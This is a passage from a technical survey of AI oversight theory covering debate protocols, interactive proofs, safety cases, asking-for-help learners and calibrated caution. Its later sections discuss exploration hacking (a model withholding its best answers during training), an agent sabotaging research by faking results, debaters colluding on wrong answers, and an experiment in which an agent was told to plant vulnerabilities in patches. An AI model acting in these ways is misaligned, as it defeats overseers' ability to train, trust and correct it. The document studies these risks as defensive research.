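In both of these papers, human judgements define what is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead assume that the claim is true or false regardless of what the person checking it thinks, and that she sometimes makes mistakes.

In this model, a language model defends a fixed claim and a person chooses what to check. Each passed check adds evidence, and she accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. She rejects it as soon as a check fails, or if she runs out of rounds before reaching the threshold. Each round has two error rates: the chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and the chance that the person performs the check incorrectly.

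Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level δ, whatever the language model does. If there are enough rounds to reach the threshold, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. The error bounds must hold after any previous conversation, but the rounds don't have to be independent.

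Both rates matter a great deal in the contract example. Suppose a correct check exposes a false claim 5 per cent of the time, and the lawyer performs 2 per cent of the checks incorrectly. If we know nothing else about her mistakes, a false claim might pass a check up to 97 per cent of the time. The table shows how many checks would keep false acceptances below 5 per cent, and how often a true claim would survive those checks if the model always answers adequately and errors are independent.

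| Lawyer's error rate per check | Checks needed | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 94% |
| 1% | 74 | 48% |
| 2% | 99 | 14% |

Longer reviews protect better against false claims but give the lawyer more chances to reject a true one. A rule that allowed a few failed checks would keep more true claims, but it would need more checks in total.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the first error rate with a conference schedule that must meet J requirements. If the schedule has a conflict, an organiser who checks one requirement at random finds a conflict with a probability of at least 1/J. With 1,000 requirements and a single conflict, that probability is 0.1 per cent. If she also makes mistakes in 0.1 per cent of her checks, a false claim could pass every time, given only these two rates, so passed checks are not guaranteed to be evidence that the claim is true.

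The language model's answers can also steer the questioner towards questions that won't expose its false claims. To guard against this, she can make a random check with a fixed probability in each round, decided before the round begins, and otherwise follow up on the conversation. If that probability is one half, her guaranteed chance of exposing a false claim in any round is half what it would be if she made a random check every round.

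Smaller checks can help because people perform them more reliably. Zhang and colleagues model reliability as a function of effort, difficulty and expertise, with fatigue limiting the number of rounds. In one example, a person checks the product of two matrices. Under the model's assumed difficulties, five small random tests meet the error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not.

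Whether real reviewers are reliable enough is a separate question. The paper's simulations used a second language model as the checker. On two sets of difficult exam questions, answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The paper also cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' assessments of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

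### Whether human judgement is robust

Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgement ought to be robust. People make mistakes, so a result that changes when a few of their answers change isn't very meaningful. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This is convincing for questions about totals and proportions. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of prompts, a false claim that the rate exceeds 10 per cent requires more than 8 per cent of the judgements to be wrong. But the margin can be small even then. If 510 of 1,000 clauses favour the client, changing ten judgements removes the majority, and catching at least one of ten wrong entries with 95 per cent probability takes about 260 checks. The lawyer would need to know the margin,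 or at least a lower limit on it, to decide how many checks to make. In the test with handwritten digits, Guan and colleagues calculated the margin from all the answers, which an overseer with 76 judgements couldn't do.

Other questions have a meaningful answer even though it depends on every judgement. One faulty clause can ruin the client, and one hidden backdoor can make a program unsafe. If the lawyer is unreliable, the verdict may be wrong, but a faulty clause would harm the client just as much.

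Simple redundancy doesn't solve this problem. If five people judge each of the 1,000 clauses and the majority decides, three wrong judgements out of 5,000 are enough to hide a faulty clause. That is 0.06 per cent of the total, compared with 0.1 per cent when one person judges each clause. Finding at least one of the three with 95 per cent probability takes about 3,160 random checks. A majority vote protects against scattered mistakes, as long as the five people don't share them, but a prover can put all its false answers on the faulty clause.

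A different kind of redundancy would make the result robust. If each question covered a random half of the contract, one faulty clause would affect about half of the answers, and five checks would expose a false record 97 per cent of the time. But the lawyer would have to read 500 clauses for each check, or 2,500 in total, whereas in a debate she would need to read only the clause that the opponent names. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn the idea of redundancy into a theory.

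Even a robust task must come with a written procedure for collecting judgements and combining them, including which judgements to collect. In the protocols of Chen and colleagues, the verifier has this procedure and lacks only the resources to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open whether similar protocols could work when the AI system performs a task nobody knows how to do.

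## Learning from a judge whose standard is unknown

Proofs about debate usually assume that both debaters know what the judge will accept, but during training they can learn this only from her verdicts. Lechner and colleagues model this as online learning and ask how many wrong answers the debaters must give before they know enough about the judge to answer correctly.

### What the debaters see

Each round of their protocol has five steps:

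1. The environment presents an input, such as a contract.
2. One debater, the Proposer, predicts one of two labels, such as "sound" or "unsound".
3. The Proposer and a second debater, the Responder, take turns making arguments, n each.
4. The judge considers the input and the arguments and announces a label, which is her verdict.
5. If the predicted label differs from the correct one, the round counts as a mistake, but nobody tells the debaters.

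The judge's verdict depends on the debaters' arguments, so it can differ from the correct label. For example, if neither debater mentions a contract's one faulty clause, the judge may approve the contract. The Proposer can therefore win with a wrong answer, or lose with a right one that it defended badly. An ordinary online learner doesn't have this problem because it sees the correct label after every round.

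### How a judge determines the correct answer

A verifier, in this model, is a rule v that turns an input and a sequence of arguments into a label. When each debater makes one argument, the Proposer can defend label y for input x if

there is an argument p such that v(x, p, r) = y for every reply r.

In longer debates, the quantifiers "there is" and "for every" alternate, as in the proof of the PSPACE theorem. A verifier is valid if, for every input, the Proposer can defend exactly one of the two labels. That label is defined as the correct one, so each valid verifier determines one target function.

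Several verifiers can determine the same target function. For example, two judges might both conclude that a contract is unsound, one only after someone mentions clause 14 and the other only after someone mentions clause 730. The debaters would therefore have to say different things to each judge.

The debaters know a set of verifiers, called the verifier class, that includes the judge's, but they don't know which one is hers. In the realisable case, all her verdicts follow her verifier.

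### Counting mistakes that nobody reports

Suppose the same contract of 40 clauses comes up in every round, and each debater may cite one clause. The judge objects to at most one clause, and she says "unsound" only when a debater cites that clause. There are 41 possible verifiers but only two possible target functions, "sound" and "unsound".

If the debaters saw the correct label after the first round, they would make at most one mistake. With verdicts alone, they have to search for the clause. They can test two clauses per round, so ruling out all 40 takes 20 rounds, and they have to predict a label in each one. Both labels remain possible as long as the judge keeps saying "sound". The safest plan is to predict each label ten times, which limits the mistakes to ten. If they predicted "sound" every time and the judge objected to one of the last two clauses, they would make 20 mistakes.

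The debaters must therefore keep a separate count of their mistakes for each target function that is still possible. After predicting "sound" nine times and "unsound" five times, they have made five mistakes if the contract is sound and nine if it is unsound. To keep both totals at ten, they should predict "unsound" in five of the remaining six rounds. An ordinary online learner can ignore its past mistakes when it plans ahead, because it already knows how many it has made.

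Lechner and colleagues generalise this calculation with a tree that describes how an environment could respond to everything the debaters might do. Each node has an input, and each branch leaving it represents a predicted label and a full sequence of arguments. With two possible arguments and one argument per debater, there are eight branches. The node at the end of a branch gives the judge's verdict and the next input. Every path through the tree has to be finite and fit at least one verifier in the class.

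For each path, they count the mistakes under every target function that still fits the verdicts, and take the largest count. The smallest of these values over all the paths is the depth of the tree, which is the number of mistakes this environment can force whatever the debaters do. The debate learning dimension of a verifier class V is the largest depth of any tree:

DLdim(V, n) = sup over trees T, min over paths q in T, max over target functions h that fit q, of m(h, q),

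where m(h, q) is the number of predictions on path q that differ from h. In the example with 40 clauses, the dimension is 10.

The main theorem applies to cooperating debaters, who share the aim of making few mistakes and choose their arguments together to learn about the judge. If they don't use randomness, their optimal mistake bound is exactly the debate learning dimension.

To prove that the debaters can't guarantee fewer than d mistakes, Lechner and colleagues let the environment follow a tree of depth d. Whatever path the debaters take, some target function fits all the verdicts and makes d of their predictions wrong, and that function could be the true one. To prove that the debaters can guarantee at most d mistakes, Lechner and colleagues have them choose their prediction and arguments in each round to minimise the largest total of past and future mistakes that the environment can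 still force. This total starts at d or less and never rises under these choices.

The restriction to debaters who don't use randomness can matter a lot. Suppose every contract is new, all of them have the same correct label, and each debater has two possible arguments. For each contract, three of the four combinations of arguments lead to the correct verdict and one leads to the wrong verdict. If the debaters choose their arguments by a fixed rule, they could pick the misleading combination every time and never find out which label is correct, so the dimension is infinite. But if they choose at random, each verdict is correct with probability 75 per cent. Lechner and colleagues show that predicting the majority of past verdicts then leads to fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the debate continues.

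### Winning with a wrong answer

The two sides in a debate normally compete. The Proposer's loss is the number of rounds in which the verdict differs from its prediction, and the Responder's loss is the number in which the verdict matches the Proposer's prediction. If both know the judge's verifier, the Proposer can keep its loss at zero by predicting the correct label and choosing arguments that no reply can defeat. If they don't know the verifier, minimising these losses can fail.

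Suppose again that one contract comes up in every round. The Proposer can open with statute or with precedent, and one of the two topics is decisive for the judge. If the Proposer raises the decisive topic, she announces the correct label whatever the Responder says. If it raises the other topic, she repeats the label that the Responder names. When the contract is unsound and statute is decisive, her verdicts are:

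| Proposer opens with | Responder says "sound" | Responder says "unsound" |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Unsound | Unsound |
| Precedent | Sound | Unsound |

The debaters know neither the correct label nor the decisive topic, so there are four possible verifiers. A good strategy for the Proposer is to pick one of the four combinations of label and topic at random, keep using it until it loses, and then pick randomly among those that haven't lost yet.

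The Responder can't win a round in which the Proposer has both the correct label and the decisive topic. In the worst case, this happens in every round, so all the Responder's strategies have the same worst-case loss. A Responder that cares only about its worst-case loss can therefore use any strategy, including repeating the Proposer's label. If it does repeat the label, and the Proposer starts with the wrong label and the topic that isn't decisive, the Proposer wins every round and never changes its answer. The Proposer starts with this combination with probability one quarter and may also switch to it after losing the first round, so the debaters are wrong in about a third of all rounds on average.

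Lechner and colleagues therefore propose that the debaters minimise regret. They call a round irrefutable if the Proposer predicts the correct label and its arguments win against every possible reply. The Responder's regret is its loss minus the number of irrefutable rounds, while the Proposer's regret is the same as its loss. A Responder that always contradicts the Proposer has no regret in this example, because it loses only irrefutable rounds. The Proposer then loses with every combination except the right one, and it tries an average of 1.5 losing combinations before finding it. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 1.5. (It is exactly 1, since one of the three losing combinations has the correct label.)

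In general, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. Suppose 80 of 100 rounds are irrefutable, and the Proposer loses 15 rounds and the Responder 85. The Proposer's regret is 15 and the Responder's is 5, so the debaters made at most 20 mistakes. The regrets add up to 20 because exactly one debater loses each round and 80 of the rounds are irrefutable. All the mistakes must be in the other 20 rounds.

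Loss minimisation fails here because it compares strategies only by their worst case. Contradicting the Proposer never does worse than repeating its label and sometimes does better, so training the Responder to win as often as possible would probably teach it to contradict. The theorem shows that a bound on worst-case loss doesn't limit the number of mistakes, but it doesn't show that training on wins and losses would produce a Responder that always agrees.

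### Partners instead of opponents

Minimising regret can also permit many mistakes. Suppose the debaters know that every new contract is sound, but they don't know the correct label of the firm's template lease. The judge always labels the lease correctly, whatever anyone says. For each new contract, one of two opening arguments is certain to persuade her that it is sound, and the other fails if the Responder objects. The Proposer has no way of knowing which argument is better.

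Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they predict "sound" for every new contract and remember the judge's verdict on the lease after seeing it once.

If every contract is new, a Proposer with an opponent loses half the rounds on average, whatever strategy it uses, so the best possible worst-case regret over T rounds is T/2. A Proposer that guesses the lease's label at random every time it appears also has a worst-case regret of T/2, so it counts as optimal. If the lease comes up in every round, this Proposer is wrong half the time and never improves.

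Lechner and colleagues conclude that training debaters to cooperate might be a promising, little-explored approach. Their example gives this only limited support, because a Proposer that remembers the verdict on the lease can learn even against an opponent, making at most one mistake. The problem is the worst-case criterion, since this Proposer has the same worst-case regret as one that keeps guessing.

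It is also unclear how to train models to cooperate in the required sense, which is to minimise the number of mistakes. The developer could program the optimal strategy directly, but she couldn't reward a neural network for avoiding mistakes that neither she nor the debaters can observe. If she rewarded both debaters whenever the verdict matched the prediction, they could agree on a wrong answer. In the example with statute and precedent, the Proposer could predict "sound" and open with precedent, and the Responder could say "sound" as well. Preventing such agreements is one of the main reasons for having an opponent.

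### When some verdicts are wrong

Lechner and colleagues also allow up to k misspecified rounds, in which the verdict may depart from the judge's own verifier. In the example with 40 clauses, suppose the judge may overlook the clause she objects to the first 100 times that a debater cites it. The debaters then have to cite each clause 101 times to rule it out, which takes 2,020 rounds. Both labels remain possible throughout, so the environment can make debaters who don't use randomness wrong in at least 1,010 of those rounds, compared with ten when every verdict is right. Half the predictions can therefore be wrong even though at most 100 verdicts, about 5 per cent, are wrong.

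The general theorem is that for every d there is a verifier class of dimension d for which any learner, even a randomized one, can be forced to make on the order of kd mistakes. For randomized learners, the published proof gives a lower bound of just under kd, but it treats both labels as equally likely even after many "sound" verdicts have made "sound" more likely. Correcting this step roughly halves the bound and leaves its order unchanged.

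Ordinary online learning is much more robust to errors. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) shows that the best mistake bound for a randomized learner grows as k + √(kd) + d, where k is the number of mistakes made by the best rule in the class and d is the Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the optimal mistake bound for a deterministic learner when some rule makes no mistakes. The following comparison sets the formula's unspecified constants to 1.

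| Setting | Mistakes with k = 100 and d = 10 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online learning | About 142 |
| Debate about the 40 clauses, without randomness | At least 1,010 in the worst case |
| Upper bound for any debate class of dimension 10, with randomness | 16,000 on average |

The ordinary bound counts disagreements with the labels the learner sees, some of which are wrong. Counting disagreements with the correct labels instead would add at most 100 mistakes, so the difference would still be large. In ordinary learning, every label is evidence about the target function, so a few wrong ones have limited influence. In the debate about the 40 clauses, a single "unsound" verdict would settle the question, and the environment can use all its errors to suppress those verdicts.

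The upper bound of 16kd holds for every verifier class of dimension d. The debaters run 4k copies of the optimal strategy for the realisable case. In each round, they predict the label that most copies choose, and one randomly chosen copy picks the arguments and learns from the verdict. Each wrong verdict reaches only one copy, so at least 3k copies have received only correct verdicts.

When the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of these have never seen a wrong verdict, so the chance that the randomly chosen copy is one of them is at least one quarter. Such a copy can be wrong at most d times in the rounds it learns from, so all copies together can be wrong at most 4kd times in those rounds. On average, the majority can be wrong at most four times as often, or 16kd times. The debaters need to know an upper limit on k in advance to decide how many copies to run.

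Errors can also make verdicts completely uninformative. In the earlier example, where a random choice of arguments leads to a correct verdict 75 per cent of the time, suppose the judge also announces the wrong label in a random third of the rounds, whatever the debaters say. Her verdict is then correct with probability ⅔ × ¾, or one half, and the debaters can only guess. If they instead saw labels that were correct two thirds of the time, they could soon identify the right one by majority.

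Both bounds depend on k, the number of misspecified rounds, so they help little with a judge who makes the same mistake on every contract of a certain kind. If she never notices the clash between clauses 14 and 730, k grows with each such contract. Everitt and colleagues found a similar limit with corrupted rewards, where more data didn't help.

### What the model leaves out

Lechner and colleagues have so far published the theory as a preprint. It covers only two labels and a finite set of possible arguments, and it does not account for computing time. If each debater makes one argument of 1,000 bits, the first node of a debate tree has 2^2001 branches, so nobody could run the optimal strategy by searching the tree.

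The debaters must also know a class that contains the judge's verifier. In the small examples, we can list every possible judge. If the judge is a real lawyer, the class would have to include all the ways she might respond to any argument about any contract. A narrow class would probably leave her out, while a very broad one might have an infinite dimension. Each round gives the debaters only one bit of information about her. Some other models of debate let the judge give a score, which could give them more.

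### Debate as a game with fixed payoffs

Earlier work on training debaters left out the problem of learning what the judge wants. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a repeated game between two players, in which a fixed table gives each player's reward for every pair of arguments. Each player tries to minimize external regret, the difference between the reward it would have earned by always using the best single argument in hindsight and the reward it actually earned.

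The table is too large to write down, since there are 2^1000 possible arguments of 1,000 bits. The players therefore use an optimisation oracle, which returns the best argument against everything the opponent has done so far. Chen, Chen and colleagues use an oracle that adds random noise to the total rewards before choosing, because an exact oracle isn't enough in general for an efficient algorithm with low regret. With this noisy oracle, a known algorithm called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader has a regret of order √(T × ln N) after T rounds with N possible arguments. For arguments of 1,000 bits, and ignoring constants, the average regret per round falls to 10 per cent after about 69,000 rounds and to 1 per cent after about 6.9 million.

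When both players have low external regret in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone. That the equilibrium answer is correct is a separate assumption. The oracle also removes the difficulty Lechner and colleagues study, because it already accounts for how the judge would reward every argument.

Chen, Chen and colleagues tested the idea of adding noise on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. They added noise to the scores that the debaters saw, made the debaters' answers more random, or did both. The judge chose the correct answer more often with each of these variants than with no change, but only the combination gave a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, since they compared three variants on a small sample.

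Most of the 2^1000 possible arguments are nonsense. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) studies games in which r of the N strategies earn more than all the others, whatever the opponent does, but the player doesn't know which ones they are. Its algorithm repeatedly queries the oracle for a best response and adds it to a list. A best response is always one of these r strategies, so the player can soon ignore the rest.

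This gives a low swap regret, which measures how much a player could have gained by replacing each strategy with another wherever it appeared. A debater might find that it should have cited statute every time it cited precedent. If good strategies of this kind exist, the swap regret is of order √(T × r³ × log r), which doesn't depend on N. With ten good strategies, the average swap regret is about 5 per cent after a million rounds, again ignoring constants. The same algorithm keeps external regret low even if no such set of good strategies exists.

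Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be too restrictive. It suits the distinction between relevant arguments and gibberish, but the value of a relevant argument usually depends on the reply. In the debate about leaving a contract without a penalty, offering a refund wins only if the client has agreed. They also haven't tested the algorithm on language models.

### Proving answers to a fixed verifier

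Training is simpler if the developer writes the verifier herself and proves that it works. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then convinces such a verifier that it is correct. For example, a model can prove that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6 by showing that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 18 − 12. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 also divides their difference, so none is larger than 6. Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers.

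The verifier's soundness holds for every input and every prover, so a wrong answer passes with probability at most s, but the model's ability to convince the verifier is only an average over some distribution of inputs. If the model convinces the verifier on a fraction β of inputs, at least a fraction β − s of its answers are correct. With β at 95 per cent and s at 1 per cent, at least 94 per cent of all answers are correct, and at most about 1.1 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. A model's failure to prove its answers is visible, whereas a Proposer in a debate may win repeatedly with a wrong answer.

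Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations in which a prover convinced the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own conversations, and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now common for language models, as an implementation of the second method. Their convergence bound covers only transcript learning and assumes that the training objective is convex, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. The objectives of large neural networks are generally not convex.

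All of this requires a verifier with proven soundness, and nobody has one for judging whether a contract is sound. Developers could instead train the verifier too. Researchers working on prover–verifier games study when the equilibria of such training correspond to valid proof systems, as Zhang and colleagues describe. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) is part of this work and contrasts its trained verifiers with the hand-written ones of self-proving models.

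*Verify to Amplify* (2026) constructs a case in which a verifier learns much less well by imitating an expert verifier than by practising with corrections. The expert never rejects a correct step, so its transcripts don't show what happens after such a rejection. A trained verifier sometimes rejects a correct step, and the model it is checking then often proposes a faulty step that never appeared in the transcripts.

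Imitation leads either to frequent rejection of correct reasoning or to a false-acceptance rate of at least order d/m, where d measures the richness of the verifier class and m is the number of training conversations. Practice with corrections reduces the false-acceptance rate to order 1/m, apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. However, the corrections come from an oracle that knows the correct labels, which the debaters of Lechner and colleagues never see.

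### From an equilibrium to a trained model

Even when the judge is reliable and honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, training may not reach that equilibrium. Low-regret results concern the average over all rounds, whereas a developer usually deploys the final model.

A small game shows the difference. The Proposer opens with statute or precedent, and the Responder wins if it has prepared for the topic the Proposer chooses. At equilibrium, both choose each topic half the time. If the Proposer instead chooses statute 60 per cent of the time, the Responder gradually prepares more for statute, so the Proposer shifts towards precedent, and then the Responder does the same.

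If both players adjust their probabilities by simultaneous gradient steps, they circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it. With a step size of 0.05, their distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 140 steps, until one player's probability reaches 0 or 100 per cent. Their average probabilities over a full circle stay close to 50 per cent, but the final model could be almost anywhere on the circle. Smaller steps slow the drift away from equilibrium, and other training methods can prevent it in simple games. No comparable guarantee exists for debates between large neural networks.

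Training can also stall before it reaches an equilibrium. In the earlier example, the Proposer keeps winning with a wrong answer and has no incentive to change as long as the Responder agrees with it. This isn't an equilibrium, because the Responder would do better by contradicting the Proposer, but training can't reinforce contradiction until the Responder tries it.

UK AISI points out that safety guarantees stated in terms of an equilibrium hold only if training has converged sufficiently. It asks whether learning theory could detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum, where no small change improves its performance but a large one might, and whether there is a critical learning rate for debate training that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. Any such result would still have to assume that the models try to do well during training, but a model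 might deliberately withhold its best answers.

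## Errors that an average guarantee permits

Suppose a trained system is guaranteed to answer correctly in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is one in 10,000 and the system makes a million decisions, the guarantee allows 100 errors without specifying which decisions they are.

Where the errors fall can matter more than their number. Suppose an error in any of ten particular decisions would ruin the firm. If errors fall at random, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is about 0.1 per cent. But a system that gets all ten wrong can still meet the guarantee, which allows 90 more errors. In general, if one kind of case makes up a fraction p of the total, an overall error rate of ε allows an error rate of up to ε/p on that kind. If certain contracts make up one case in 10,000, the system could get every one of them wrong and still meet the guarantee.

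An average-case guarantee limits the error rate to ε over some mix of cases, while a worst-case guarantee holds for every case. Getting from the first to the second by reducing ε takes a lot of testing. For a 95 per cent chance of no errors in a million decisions, even independent errors would have to be as rare as one in 20 million. Confirming that rate would take nearly 60 million error-free tests, each with a known right answer.

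### A setting that tolerates errors

Buhl and colleagues accept that some errors will occur and look for a setting where they do little harm. Following Christiano, they call a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do and k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with the total value at stake.

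Suppose the system keeps training on the cases it meets in deployment, and its debate training leaves an error rate of ε′. Compared with an aligned system, its total loss over T decisions is then at most of order

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T.

With k = 10, ε′ = 1/10,000 and a million decisions, the first term is 10,000ρ and the second is 100ρ, ignoring constants. The first term comes from learning, and its average per decision shrinks towards zero. The second stays at ρ/10,000 per decision however long training continues, so its total exceeds the first term after ten billion decisions.

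The sketch by Buhl and colleagues concerns an AI agent that does AI research in an isolated datacentre. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a paper, and developers reset the datacentre. The main risk considered is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument that it can't has four claims, which rest partly on proofs and partly on assumptions.

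| Claim | What mathematics can supply | What remains to be assumed or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that suitable debaters with limited computing power exist | Training finds them, and the models don't hold back good arguments |
| At such an equilibrium, at most a fraction ε′ of answers are wrong | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Examining every argument would give true answers, and small changes in probabilities would not alter them |
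| The error rate stays below ε in deployment | Regret bounds for continued training | Developers retrain often enough and on the right cases |
| An error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm | A calculation of how many bad actions to expect | Sabotage takes more bad actions than that |

The first claim needs more than convergence. A model might avoid a winning argument during training so that training can't reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward, but they don't know how to get one. One idea is to use the best of many answers from a trusted model as a lower limit on what good exploration should find. They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle, but they call this view "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

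They also leave it blank for the second claim's stability condition, which prover-estimator debate requires. That claim has another gap, because a debater might use "material breach" in different senses in different parts of an argument. A judge who sees only the last small question would not notice, and prover-estimator debate does nothing to prevent it.

The fourth claim depends on how errors cluster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, its error rate is one in 1,000, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million contains ten or more. But the average would be the same if every tenth run contained ten errors and the others none, and the agent could then sabotage 10 per cent of its papers. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible, and they reset the datacentre so that errors can't build up between runs,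 though this doesn't prevent clustering within a run. They also note that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims fail because continued training corrects an error only after it has happened. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying similar checks to candidate actions before the system carries one out. UK AISI lists this as an open problem, along with how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε cases. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

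*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more broadly. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. According to the paper, alignment researchers rarely do this and instead concentrate on justifying a finished system.

### Asking before acting

An agent that asks a person what to do in unfamiliar cases can learn without first making a dangerous mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses such an agent. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent never observes these probabilities.

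Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at one step, so the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of the payoffs. At a risk of one in 10,000 per step, the chance of surviving a million steps is practically zero, so a low average risk is not enough. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the number of steps grows, while the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of inputs.

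The main assumption, local generalisation, is that similar inputs call for similar actions. If the agent responds to input x with the action the mentor would take for x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose inputs are random points on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and L is 1. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other has a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges to one in 20,000 in the middle. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps learns nothing about at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor's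 is 100 per cent. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose share of questions approaches zero has worst-case regret that approaches 1.

They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, for example because its Littlestone dimension is finite. Their algorithm has two parts:

1. It learns which policies in the class fit the mentor's answers, asking at random moments to get more of them. This limits the number of mistakes.
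2. Before acting, it looks for a similar input on which the mentor chose the proposed action. If there is none within a set distance, it asks. This limits the cost of each mistake.

When each input is described by n numbers, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. For n = 1 and a million steps, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, as many as in the example at the start. But each mistake adds at most about one in 10,000 to the risk of catastrophe, or about 1 per cent in total. The agent asks about 100,000 questions, or one for every ten inputs.

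The result becomes much weaker as n grows. With ten numbers per input, the agent needs about 10^42 steps to get the regret down to 1 per cent and the questions down to one input in ten. After a million steps, it would still be asking questions on roughly 70 per cent of inputs. Describing a contract probably takes far more than ten numbers.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward where some actions have permanent effects. Without help, such an agent may have no way to tell an untried action that leads to high reward forever from one that leads to low reward forever. The paper proves that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also brings the agent's average reward close to the mentor's. Earlier results of this kind required a finite number of states,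 so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

The guarantee depends on how the agent measures similarity. Two contracts may differ only in clause 730 and still call for opposite verdicts. Plaut and colleagues discuss a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk jumps at 3 mm. A suitable measure would place spots of 3 and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent needs to know only how far an input is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about, not the whole measure, but someone still has to provide a reliable detector of unfamiliar cases. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if she overlooks the clash between clauses 14 and 730, the agent can approve the contract without incurring regret.

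UK AISI asks for a result that covers both irreversible traps and an environment outside the class the learner considers. Plaut and colleagues handle the traps, but they assume that the mentor's policy is in the learner's class.

### Adjusting caution after each loss

When no mentor is available but harm becomes visible afterwards, a developer can control how often harm occurs. Overman and Bayati, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let an agent propose several actions, including a baseline that is always safe, such as doing nothing. Each action has a utility U. A group of weaker overseers scores every action, and the penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the baseline. The system picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where λ sets the level of caution.

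After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ by η × (ℓ − α), where α is the target loss rate and η is the step size. If α is 5 per cent and η is 0.3, a harmful action (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one (ℓ = 0) lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore undo the effect of one harmful action, so λ has no net change when one action in 20 is harmful, which is the target rate.

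The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Let λ̄ be a level of caution at which the baseline always wins. Above λ̄ there are no losses, so λ falls and can never exceed λ̄ + η. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss over the first t actions is therefore at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/t.

If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the limit is 8.7 per cent after 300 actions and 5.1 per cent after 10,000. The inputs can arrive in any order, even one an adversary has chosen. But the proof requires the overseers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline, because no amount of caution would rule out an action with the same score.

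Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch. In about half the cases, it was told to plant a vulnerability in the thorough patch. They scored each patch using ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each with four random files for context, and used the minimal patch as the baseline.

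Always choosing the minimal patch solved 12 per cent of the problems, and none of the patches had planted flaws. Always choosing the thorough patch solved 29 per cent, but 55 per cent of the patches had planted flaws. The last column below shows the percentage of problems that a random mix of these two policies would solve, on average, at the same rate of flaws.

| Target α | Patches with planted flaws | Problems solved | Solved by a random mix |
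|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
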